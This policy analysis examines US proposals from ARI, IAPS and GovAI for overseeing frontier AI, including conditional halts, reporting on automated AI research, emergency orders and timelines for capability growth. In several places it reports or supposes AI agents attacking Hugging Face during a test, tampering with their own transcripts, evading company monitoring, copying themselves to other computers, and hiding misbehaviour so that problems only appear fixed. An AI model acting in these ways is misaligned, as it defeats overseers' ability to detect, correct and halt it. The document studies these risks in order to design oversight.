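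Critics who favor a pause were not satisfied. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Casar replied that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. If that assertion is wrong, doing the same work more slowly might only postpone the disaster.

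### Belief or political strategy

Pause advocates also worry that modest proposals make theirs look extreme. Guthrie and Lieu gave them some reason to in October, when both ruled out slowing AI development and backed a kill switch instead. A legislator who has voted for a kill switch can claim to have dealt with the danger. Stricter proposals may also help modest ones, since ARI's blueprint looks moderate beside a bill that bans superintelligence. Both effects are hard to measure, and the attack on Hugging Face probably changed the 2026 debate more than either did.

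A group might prefer conditional halts because it thinks AI can be made safe while development continues, or because it thinks Congress would never pass a pause. ARI's writing contains reasons of both kinds. Its principles advise policymakers to suspend judgment about how fast AI will advance, and that uncertainty is a good reason to prefer a halt that takes effect only when evidence appears. Its blueprint also calls AI a field in which "America cannot afford to fall behind". ARI may sincerely believe this, but a lobbying group would also write it to win over legislators who worry about China.

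ARI seems to believe in conditional halts, rather than privately wanting a general pause and leaving it out only to get a bill passed. It describes the blueprint as a statement of its "legislative intent and aspiration" and published its minimum conditions separately, so the blueprint would have been the natural place to mention a general pause. In September, the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slower pace, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted Congress to act on their calls, yet ARI asked for enforceable oversight rather than a pause. This evidence is limited, because Republicans still controlled the House and a group that asks for too much can lose access to them.

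Strategy explains the details better than ARI's uncertainty about AI, which gives no reason to require imminent harm for an emergency order, or to mention stopping deployment but not development in the minimum conditions. Both choices make the proposals easier to defend against the charge that officials could shut down a company on speculation.

The groups' audiences probably do more than their legal status or funding to explain why they do not propose a general pause. IAPS writes mainly for US officials who emphasise national security, and it would be hard to persuade an administration whose president dismisses the danger to stop American developers. Legal status explains little, since ARI, as a 501(c)(4), could lobby for a pause as freely as for anything else. Coefficient Giving funds both GovAI and ARI, but the grants do not show that it shaped their views, because a funder may choose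 groups that already agree with it.

The GovAI and IAPS papers openly discussed halts in 2023, when AI was far less capable. Alaga and Schuett designed a pause that could spread to the whole industry, and O'Brien and colleagues included permanent shutdown among their options. The papers do not show what these researchers, let alone their organisations, thought about a general pause by late 2026. Their preference for conditional halts does not mean they expected AI to be safe.

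## Whether rules take effect before the capabilities they govern

A conditional halt requires both someone with the legal power to order it and staff who can find the danger. In late 2026 the federal government had little of either. ARI's blueprint would supply both, but if Congress passed it, a regulator would still have to hire people and write standards. How much that delay matters depends on how quickly AI improves.

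### What the groups say about timing

The groups' own statements offer little evidence that their approach comes from "moderate timelines", the expectation that extremely capable AI will arrive in decades rather than in a few years.

In GovAI's annual report, Garfinkel writes that about ten years ago, when the most impressive AI systems played Go and Atari games, GovAI's founders believed AI was likely to transform the world "in the coming decades". He now says the transformation "has begun", and points out that people with no technical background can produce complex software. He gives no date for any later milestone, such as AI that does research without human help.

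IAPS is more specific. In May 2026, Rosen and Covino wrote that fully automated researchers "may exist within several years", which could mean 2028 or 2032 but probably doesn't mean decades. Another IAPS memo, *Scaling Securely*, sets out what the executive branch should do within six months to prepare for "rapid and unpredictable jumps" in capability.

ARI doesn't give a date, and its blueprint leaves open whether automating AI research will lead to runaway acceleration or stall. But ARI does say that the plan's reviews of standards and examinations of developers "work only if frontier capabilities advance at a pace the cycles can match".

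"Moderate timelines" describes what some of the proposals need rather than what the groups say they expect. ARI's rising minimum standard needs several years of fairly steady progress to work as designed.

### From a proposal to the first examination

Lead times vary widely among the state laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than 18 months later. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Disclosure can start sooner than audits because the largest developers already have most of the documents it requires, while an audit also needs qualified auditors.

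A federal law would probably take longer. Obernolte and Trahan were still revising the FRONTIER Act in November 2026, five months after their first draft. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Trahan released a summary on 19 November under which the bill would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one, but no new bill text had appeared a week later. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes the House will approve the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. In September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, already described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut".

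Democrats will control the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so four Republicans would have to support it. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat.

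Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recommends in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that popular measures be attached to bills a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. That could work for CAISI's budget or for chip controls. A complete system of standards and examinations would be harder to attach, because it is long and contested.

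The table gives estimates of when ARI's system would start to work if Congress passed it in August 2027, a year after ARI published the blueprint, or in April 2029, under the next president. The time allowed for each stage is an assumption, and a year would be quick for a federal agency to write its first standards in a new field.

| Stage | Time allowed | Passed in August 2027 | Passed in April 2029 |
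|---|---|---|---|
| Developers file frameworks, the regulator hires examiners, and compliance checks begin | 6 months | February 2028 | October 2029 |
| The regulator sets minimum standards | 12 months | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Examiners finish checking frameworks against those standards | 3 months | May 2029 | January 2031 |
| The system expires unless Congress renews it | 9 years from passage | August 2036 | April 2038 |

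On these assumptions, the first check on whether a framework is adequate would be completed 21 months into the system's nine years. Compliance checks would start 15 months earlier, but they would only show whether developers were keeping promises they had written themselves.

Six months for hiring may be optimistic. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which IAPS also published, found that even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months per appointment. Some of the faster routes also exclude the people the government most needs. One programme lets agencies share the cost of borrowed staff, but excludes staff from for-profit companies, including the AI developers. Agencies can hire private-sector experts as consultants, but consultants are not allowed to do the work of regular employees.

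The government would also start with a small agency. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year and has no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its British counterpart has about eight times the budget. The $84 million that IAPS wants for CAISI would roughly close that gap, but the centre would have to find and train several times its present staff.

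A crisis could shorten the first stage. Wiblin thinks another shocking incident might make politicians far more willing to act, and he urges people to draft good legislation beforehand. If Congress had a finished bill and passed it within a month, the time from the blueprint to the first completed adequacy check would fall from 33 months to 22. The rest of the delay comes from hiring, writing standards and doing examinations, which a vote in Congress cannot speed up much.

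### How far AI could advance during the delay

If a capability doubles at a steady rate, its growth during a delay is:

growth = 2^(T ÷ d)

Here T is the length of the delay and d is the doubling time. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which is probably too short because METR later cut its time horizon values for recent models by up to 20%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated 4 to 4.5 months in April, close to the four months that Rosen and Covino give for model performance.

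| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 18 months (blueprint to first compliance checks) | 6 times | 23 times | 71 times |
| 33 months (blueprint to first completed adequacy check) | 26 times | 300 times | 2,500 times |

If a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, then 18 months later its successors could complete tasks of about two and a half working weeks at the slowest of these rates, nine weeks at the middle rate and 28 weeks at the fastest. The bottom row is much less reliable, because growth of 2,500 times would mean tasks that take one person 20 years, and nobody has evidence that the trend will continue that far.

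How dangerous a model is often depends on whether it can finish one particular task, so a time horizon 23 times longer does not make it 23 times as dangerous. If a serious cyberattack takes a skilled person 160 hours, models with 16-hour and 50-hour horizons may both fail at it. Going from 100 to 200 hours could matter far more than all the earlier growth.

For such a task, a regulator needs to know how long it has before models can do it:

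time left = d × log₂(hours the task takes ÷ current time horizon)

The horizon must double 3.3 times to go from 16 to 160 hours. That would take about 23 months if it doubles every seven months, 13 months if it doubles every four, and 10 months if it doubles every 89 days. A rule that took effect after 18 months would arrive five months before the horizon reached 160 hours at the slowest rate, and five months after at the middle rate. This is a rough guide, because a model might succeed at the attack half the time and still fail in ways that alert the victim.

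Other conditions also affect the danger. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the trial with novices found that skill at answering biology questions did not carry over well to laboratory work. The number of people who want to carry out attacks is not growing as fast as AI capabilities. Defenders can use better models too, although they may take longer to benefit. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) says that when Anthropic's Mythos model proved good at finding software flaws, a few weeks' head start might have been enough for defenders to repair their programs. Vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take much longer to prepare. A biological capability can therefore call for earlier action than a cyber capability that arrives on the same date.

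### Forecasts of different milestones

Forecasts of powerful AI range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because they concern different achievements.

| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Wiblin, citing new evidence that includes a METR report | AI can do all AI research and development | Possibly as soon as 2027 |
| Rosen and Covino | Fully automated researchers | Possibly within several years of 2026 |
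| Forecasting Research Institute, survey published in June 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

The first two rows give early possible dates, while the third gives the middle of a range of expected dates. The third milestone is also much harder to reach, since a single occupation in which AI still lags would delay it. Somebody could therefore believe both that AI might automate AI research in 2028 and that it will not surpass lawyers, teachers and managers until the 2040s. But automated research would probably bring the later milestone closer, so anyone who holds both views has to explain why faster research would make so little difference.

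Wiblin wants the government to slow AI development and is summarising other people's evidence, so his date is best treated as a scenario to prepare for. The survey is more systematic, but its date is a poor guide to when safety rules are needed. A model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon long before it can do every office job. Experts have also predicted AI progress too late before, as AI matched top virologists on laboratory questions several years earlier than they expected.

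### How soon each proposal could work

The executive branch can act within days. In June 2026 the White House set up voluntary pre-release testing, and less than two weeks later it imposed the restrictions that took Anthropic's models off the market. A national security memo from the same month gave agencies until October to create a programme for joint testing and sharing threat intelligence with frontier developers, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

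Other executive deadlines lead only to reports. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy, and it must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report should arrive around 1 February 2027, but it will not require companies to do anything.

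Leicht and Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment think the government should begin with executive action and build towards legislation. They recommend voluntary reviews through CAISI, and say CAISI should develop tests for open models now because nobody can produce good ones at the last minute. They also warn that a government without trained staff or agreed standards may have to choose between a crackdown and doing nothing. The June restrictions support that warning. Officials acted quickly, but neither the companies nor the public knew what standard a model had to meet.

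Measures that need equipment or enforcement staff take longer. BIS's November rule on rented computing power is already in force, and Avellar chose chip checks that the government could introduce in about a year. The accredited private auditors that IAPS wants do not exist yet, so they would probably come later.

| Likely lead time | Proposals | What could hold them up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks to months | Evaluators inside companies; CAISI tests of internal models by agreement; tighter limits on H200 licences | A company or the White House refuses |
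| About a year | Checks on chip locations and buyers; a larger CAISI | Congress provides too little money, or hiring is slow |
| Two to five years | ARI's federal standards and examinations | A veto, or slow rulemaking |
| Several years, if at all | ARI's private verifiers; a capability-based definition of a frontier model | No market develops, or the tests are not good enough |

A general pause would also take time to set up. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require governments to install special hardware in data centres and build a shared facility that both sides trusted. The United States could order its own companies to stop much sooner, but it could not yet check in this way whether China had stopped too.

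### What fast progress would do to the proposals

If AI could do all AI research by the end of 2027, the regulator in ARI's blueprint would have been hiring for only four months and no minimum standards would exist, even if Congress had passed the blueprint that August. If AI reached that point in mid-2030 instead, passage in August 2027 would have given examiners about a year to apply the standards. If Congress passed the law in 2029, the standards would not be in effect by either date.

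If models changed completely between reviews, the parts of ARI's plan that depend on learning from experience would be weakened most. A regulator could not raise its minimum standard gradually, and private verifiers might win accreditation too late to help the government when it most needed them.

Duties that do not require a regulator to predict capabilities would hold up better. An employee can report a concealed test result whatever the model can do, and a company can report a model's escape within hours. These duties require someone in government who can respond, but not a finished set of technical standards.

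The AI Kill Switch Act is another quick measure, giving the Homeland Security Department 90 days after enactment to write the rules. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill would probably not have applied. If progress speeds up because companies use new models internally, those models could also fall outside the bill.

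The relative value of different export controls depends on how fast AI progresses. If the next two years were decisive, limits on H200 sales and remote access would matter more, because they reduce the number of chips Chinese developers can buy or rent for training in 2027. Controls on chipmaking equipment would matter less, because they mainly affect how many chips China can produce later. They would matter much more if AI took decades to reach the most dangerous capabilities.

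A late law could still be useful if no earlier model has caused irreversible harm. Standards that take effect in 2029 would not cover a model released in 2027, but they would cover the more capable models released after 2029. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that the first failure of a superhuman system would be final should value a late law much less than someone who expects several smaller failures first.

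Slow progress would create a different problem for ARI. If its law passed in August 2027 and the experts' median date of 2050 were correct, the system would expire in 2036, 14 years before AI outperformed professionals across office work. Congress would have to renew it, perhaps after years without a disaster, and companies could then argue that the country had never needed it.

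## Provisions for much faster AI progress

ARI's proposed federal standards would probably take two to five years to take effect, and AI may be doing most AI research before then. ARI proposes requiring developers to report how much of their research they have automated. GovAI researchers have worked on how to measure this automation, and IAPS has planned for emergencies and for steering automated research towards safety.

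### How AI research could speed itself up

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems take over more of the research that produces new AI systems. This in effect gives a company a larger and faster research staff, which builds better AI systems that can do still more of the research. If the loop became strong enough, years of progress could happen in months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion. Alan Chan of GovAI is the first author, and his co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

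They focus on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips depend on factories that take years to build. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

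Reviews held at fixed intervals would struggle to keep up. At ten times today's pace, what is now a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks, and about two and a half years' worth would occur between a regulator's quarterly reports.

### Evidence for and against the loop

Companies have already automated a lot of the work. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. More AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean faster research, because people may spend the time they save checking it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced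 researchers can finish in hours or days.

Even full automation would not set off the loop if new ideas became harder to find too quickly. Researchers summarise this with a number, r, roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency also doubles the research staff, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. But these estimates come from limited historical data about human researchers, and nobody has observed a fully automated AI company.

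Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider whether AI progress could already keep accelerating if companies added no more people or chips. Their condition uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%:

a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate at which researchers improve them, b is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, and c is the effect of AI capability on the rate of improvement. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a has been well below 1, because people make the easy discoveries first. If a were 0.4, for example, b × c would have to exceed 0.6.

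They calculate that the condition would hold if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents launched. Over ten points, research would become 2.4 times as productive at 9% and four times at 15%. So they think the loop cannot yet sustain itself, but they find that the gain per point has been rising. The loop could fall short now even if r is above 1, because r describes what would happen after AI had taken over all the research.

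Other constraints could slow the loop. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause explosive progress if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is not known whether experiments have to grow this way. A training run can also take three months or more, although developers can keep improving a model afterwards without starting a new run. AI might improve much faster at AI research, where an agent can check many results quickly, than in biology, where it has to wait for laboratory work.

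A fast loop is therefore plausible enough to plan for, but the evidence does not show when it might happen. The companies hold most of the missing data. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, public knowledge of the automation of AI research and development depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily, and the recent transparency laws do not focus on it.

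### ARI's filings

Under ARI's blueprint, each covered developer would report on its automated research every quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI adapted this schedule from the rules requiring American public companies to publish quarterly results and disclose major events in between. Automated research is one of the blueprint's five risk domains, but ARI proposes separate filings for it because it could speed up the other four risks and people oversee less of the research as AI does more of it.

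The filings would rely on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of compute a developer devotes to autonomous work in each of four categories of activity. A developer's own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' work that AI replaced, would only supplement these figures. Congress would define the categories broadly so that they still apply when companies change how they build AI, and the regulator would write the measurement rules.

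The reported share of compute used by a company's agents could stay the same even if their capability jumped. For example, the agents might use 30% of the company's compute both before and after an upgrade, but get three times as much done with it afterwards. The regulator would also need to measure what the agents produce.

Each filing would also state how much of the AI's work people had examined, and whether human oversight was still meaningful. ARI's test has four main conditions:

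- People can and do intervene before the AI's work enters the wider research process.
- The AI produces work slowly enough for a supervisor to assess each distinct action.
- The supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
- The review procedure gives people real control over the AI's autonomous decisions.

ARI's condition about speed could soon become hard to meet. If 50 reviewers each spend 30 hours a week checking agents' work, at 15 minutes an item, they can check 6,000 items a week. That is everything if the agents produce 6,000 items a week, but only 10% if they produce 60,000. If one of the 60,000 contained a hidden flaw and the reviewers chose items at random, there would be a 90% chance that they never checked it. Read literally, the condition would no longer be met well before output reached that level. ARI does not propose a penalty or a halt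 for failing the test.

The government would keep the filings confidential and publish a combined report every year. Developers would publish summaries only about safety, evaluation and oversight, where they have fewer trade secrets. A worrying filing could lead to an examination, and the findings could lead to stricter reporting duties for the developer or influence the next set of standards. ARI's proposal would penalise a developer that failed to keep the required records, but not one that corrected an honest mistake.

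### What GovAI researchers would measure

Six months before the paper on an intelligence explosion, Alan Chan and other researchers had already worked on what companies should track. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures. Several of them concern what the authors call the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation can narrow or widen the gap. Agents keep detailed logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. But agents also produce more work to check, and people who stop doing the research may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

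| What a regulator needs to know | ARI's filings | Measures in the GovAI paper |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the research AI does | Share of compute devoted to autonomous work | Use of compute, researchers' time, staff numbers, compute's share of research spending |
| Whether people still catch mistakes | Share of AI output that people examine | Defects in AI output at different levels of oversight |
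| Whether monitoring would catch sabotage | Conditions for meaningful oversight | Tests in which researchers tell an AI to sabotage experiments |
| Whether progress has accelerated | Extra filing after a material change | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given test score |

The defect measure would be a useful addition to ARI's filings because it would distinguish a company that examines 10% of its agents' work and finds almost no serious defects from one that examines 30% and keeps finding them. The sabotage tests would show whether a company's monitoring works, but not how likely an AI is to attempt sabotage without instructions.

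Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, and name four promising metrics to cover: how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts research, how compute is distributed, and how much of research spending goes to compute. ARI's blueprint leaves most of the detail to rulemaking, so the regulator it proposes could probably add these.

### IAPS's emergency measures

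Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American intelligence agencies, to develop warning indicators with CAISI and the National Cyber Director. The indicators would show when AI was approaching a capability that threatened national security, and officials would agree in advance on how to respond. This would save time in a crisis because officials would not first have to debate what a warning meant.

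However, the two responses they give as examples are stronger export controls and more investment in automated defence. Those would help against a foreign developer that is catching up, and Rosen and Covino estimate that China is seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Neither response would stop an American company whose research had accelerated out of control. Officials could add a domestic response, such as an immediate examination, but they would need legal authority for it.

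The government would also need people who understood the warning. Rosen and Covino propose a National AI Reserve Corps of experts who already have security clearances and could join the government temporarily. If an incident passed a set level of severity, a Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats (REACT) would bring in some of them to assess the threat and the response plans. The council could advise but not order a company to stop.

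A reserve would avoid the months that even expedited federal hiring takes. But many of the people who best understand frontier research work for the companies that do it. A reservist from a competitor might see valuable secrets, while one from the company in trouble would have a reason to play down the danger. The corps would need conflict-of-interest rules in place before an emergency, and enough academics and former employees that it didn't have to rely on current employees.

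IAPS has also planned how the United States and China could use their agreed channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. It recommends a standard text template, says whom each government should notify, and gives examples of when to use the channel. A template would reduce misunderstandings if, for example, agents from an American company got into Chinese computer networks and Beijing took this for a deliberate attack. IAPS has separately proposed a wider dialogue on AI risks that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea.

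It is harder to decide whether to notify China of a jump in capability that has stayed inside an American company. A warning might help China prepare, but it would also reveal that a rival could soon gain a large military advantage. Chan and colleagues point out that this prospect could lead other states to threaten or take pre-emptive action.

In *Scaling Securely*, a late-2026 memo, IAPS plans for sudden jumps in capability, which is direct evidence that the organisation does not count on steady progress. The memo's recommendations cover only six months, too little time for anything that needs a long fight in Congress. IAPS wants the government to gain more oversight while preserving the American technological lead. Those aims could conflict after a jump at an American company, since stopping its research might give up some of the lead.

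### A sudden jump, day by day

A rule that required tests only after training would miss improvements made without training a new model. For example, a developer might connect an internal model to new research software that cuts the time its agents need for experiments from two weeks to two days. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), who include GovAI's founder Allan Dafoe, call such improvements "non-model gains". These gains can come from more computing power while the model runs, better software around it, or restricted assets that the developer adds. Goemans and colleagues argue that rules focused on the model itself become less effective as more progress comes from these sources.

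The table assumes that the court has 14 days to rule, because ARI proposes a fixed period without specifying its length.

| Day | What happens | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | The agents' research becomes seven times faster | Nobody is measuring their speed |
| 3 (Wednesday) | A manager notices the change | The company decides that it is not material |
| 9 (Tuesday) | The company files on the last permitted day | It files late or plays down the change |
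| 10 (Wednesday) | Examiners arrive and ask for the agents' logs | Too few examiners understand them, or the agents have altered them |
| 12 (Friday, 5 p.m.) | Examiners report that agents are evading the company's monitoring, and an official orders a halt | Officials disagree about whether harm is imminent |
| 15 (Monday, before 5 p.m.) | The government asks a court to extend the order | It misses the 72-hour limit and the order lapses |
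| 29 (Monday) | The court upholds the order | The evidence is insufficient, or the court runs out of time |

The halt would come 11 days after the jump. Working seven times faster, the agents could by then do research that would have taken 77 days at the old pace, though a shortage of chips might reduce this. ARI's supervisors might already be working with the company and notice the change before the company filed, which would save up to a week.

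ARI's blueprint is inconsistent about when the four business days begin. In one passage they start when the developer discovers the change, and in a table they start when the change happens. In this example, the table would require a filing by the first Friday, four days earlier, but a company can't report a change it hasn't noticed. A rule could start the period when a competent developer should have noticed the change, which would give companies a reason to look for changes.

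The worst failure is that nobody at the company notices that its AI agents are doing research faster. The next quarterly filing might be almost three months away, and it might show nothing unusual if the agents were using the same share of compute as before. At seven times their old speed, the agents could do in 90 days the research that would previously have taken them 630 days.

OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Its technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026 and the discovery to 20 July. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* dates the public disclosure to 21 July, a day later. A deadline that started with discovery would therefore not have shortened the main delay. The agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which are records that examiners would depend on. IAPS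 has suggested placing decoys inside companies' systems to catch agents that take unauthorised actions, which could provide evidence independent of those transcripts.

If the examiners found only that research had become much faster, the government would probably lose in court, because speed alone is not imminent harm. In the example, the government wins only because the agents were evading the company's monitoring.

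A halting condition in the developer's own safety framework would avoid much of this. It might require the company to stop its agents whenever their research speed doubled, until it had completed a new safety review. The agents would then stop on day 3, without an official or a judge. Suppose the company has a 70% chance of noticing the jump and a 90% chance of then obeying its framework. The halt would work 63% of the time:

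0.7 × 0.9 = 63%

To stop the agents by emergency order, the government would need several more things to go right. Suppose the company again notices 70% of the time and reports the change honestly in 90% of those cases. If examiners then have a 70% chance of finding strong evidence, officials a 90% chance of acting on it and the court an 80% chance of agreeing, the order would succeed only about half as often:

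0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 32%

The probabilities are unknown, but a longer chain has more steps that can fail. Both routes depend on somebody noticing, so better measurement inside the company would help.

A halt would also do little to stop agents that had already copied themselves to other computers. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to run some automated research on isolated networks, and preparing with data centre operators to pause particular research jobs, so that the operators could help if a developer was slow to act. They also warn that a government could abuse a badly designed power by slowing research at every company except one it favoured.

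### Whether reporting slows anything

Under ARI's proposal, a company could tell the regulator that AI now does nearly all its research, and then carry on. The regulator would never penalise a company solely for a truthful disclosure. People who want a pause can reasonably object that the filings would help officials understand the danger better without reducing it.

ARI's answer depends on the rest of the blueprint. In the extra filing, the developer would have to list any responses in its safety framework that the change had activated. If one of those was a halt, the regulator would know at once that the halt should have begun. The protection for truthful filings is useful because developers would have a strong reason to hide automation if reporting it led straight to a penalty. But a framework with weak thresholds could let a company report a large jump and keep going until the regulator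 strengthened the standards.

Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposed a stricter rule. Developers would look for early signs that AI could greatly speed up AI progress, and pause if they found them unless specified protections were already in place. This would slow a company down even if examiners had found no imminent harm. The proposal would need well-chosen warning signs, and a company that adopted it voluntarily could later drop it.

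Governments could also limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, one of the options in Chan and colleagues' September paper. Such a limit would address speed directly, but the regulator would need a reliable measure of capability, and models often reach the maximum scores on tests just when they are improving fastest. The filings would help officials choose a limit. They could also show that research was slowing, in which case a limit might be unnecessary.

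### Steering automated research towards safety

IAPS's *Differential Automation*, by Rosen and Covino, proposes that an "effective share" of the research companies do with frontier models go to security-critical work, so that automation speeds up safeguards along with capabilities. It suggests that the White House secure voluntary commitments from companies to set aside some of their compute for this work, which would include making models more robust and controllable and developing defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. The Energy Department would buy computing power and negotiate access to frontier models so that the government could do similar research itself.

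The main objection is that automation may favour capability research no matter how a company divides its compute. An agent that tries to make a model faster or better at mathematics can measure its success. Safety is harder to measure, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour, so an agent could appear to have fixed a problem it had only hidden. Chan and colleagues cite this as a reason safety research may be harder to accelerate.

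Suppose a company gives 10% of its research compute to safety and 90% to capabilities. Automation then makes each unit of capability research ten times as productive, but each unit of safety research only three times. Before automation, the company did nine times as much capability research as safety research. Afterwards it does 30 times as much:

(90 × 10) ÷ (10 × 3) = 30

To restore the old ratio, the company would have to raise the safety share to about 27%:

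(73 × 10) ÷ (27 × 3) ≈ 9

A fixed share would therefore not be enough if automation helped capability research more than safety research. IAPS can reply that this is a reason to set a larger share, and that some safety research already automates well. Anthropic's agents reduced known alignment failures when they had benchmarks. But more compute might do little about failures that nobody can measure. In that case the company would have to slow its capability research until people had worked out how to measure them.

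Companies would also have an incentive to classify ordinary product work as safety work. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. An outside reviewer would have to judge whether the company would have done the work anyway. Voluntary commitments would be weakest on this point, because each company could write its own definition of safety work.

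The Institute for Progress (IFP) would make the shift conditional on automated research crossing a threshold for severe risk. Companies would then have an incentive to move resources from the dangerous activity into safer automation, protection for society or wider use of existing AI. This would slow the riskiest research without requiring companies to leave their chips idle. It would also be less of a burden than a permanent quota if the danger never appeared, but it would start later and depend on officials being able to detect when the threshold had been crossed.

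Some defences cannot keep pace however much compute they receive. AI might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute it, so governments would need to build up medical supplies and factories before a speed-up began.

### How the requests have changed since 2025

Organisations can also prepare for uncertain progress by revising their proposals. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, IAPS asked the government to stay ready to adjust as AI developed. Its 2026 memos add specific arrangements for doing so, including the warning indicators, REACT and a six-month plan for sudden jumps. IAPS still pursues the submission's other aims through its work on outside evaluators and chips.

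Rosen and Covino wrote their memo partly in response to Anthropic's judgment that the hacking abilities of its Mythos Preview model made it too dangerous for public release. But the reserve corps developed an older idea, since a 2025 report that IAPS published with LawAI had already considered how to bring outside experts into government during a crisis. IAPS says the White House's June 2026 executive order advanced several of the memo's recommendations but left important questions about implementation unresolved.

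Chan's two papers show a faster change among GovAI researchers. In March 2026, he and his co-authors recommended that companies start tracking automation and that governments support them, including through confidential reporting systems. By September, he and a larger group wanted policymakers to consider compulsory reporting, outside evaluation before companies used new models internally, and limits on the pace of progress. An earlier GovAI submission to the White House's science office had called for rules specific to frontier models, but the September paper goes further by suggesting that governments might regulate the speed of development. The two papers may differ partly because they had different co-authors and purposes, since the March one was mainly about measurement.

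ARI's proposed law would let the regulator change both the standards and the details of the filings without returning to Congress. That would be quicker than seeking a new statute each time AI improves, but the regulator would still have to collect evidence and write rules.

Revising requests later is a hedge against faster AI progress only if the new measures take effect in time. IAPS published its memo in May 2026, 14 months after its March 2025 submission. At ten times today's pace, AI would make almost 12 years' worth of progress in that time. An organisation that waited for a speed-up before changing its requests would probably be too late, so measures that officials can prepare now, such as halting conditions and a reserve of cleared experts, are more valuable than the ability to propose better ones later.
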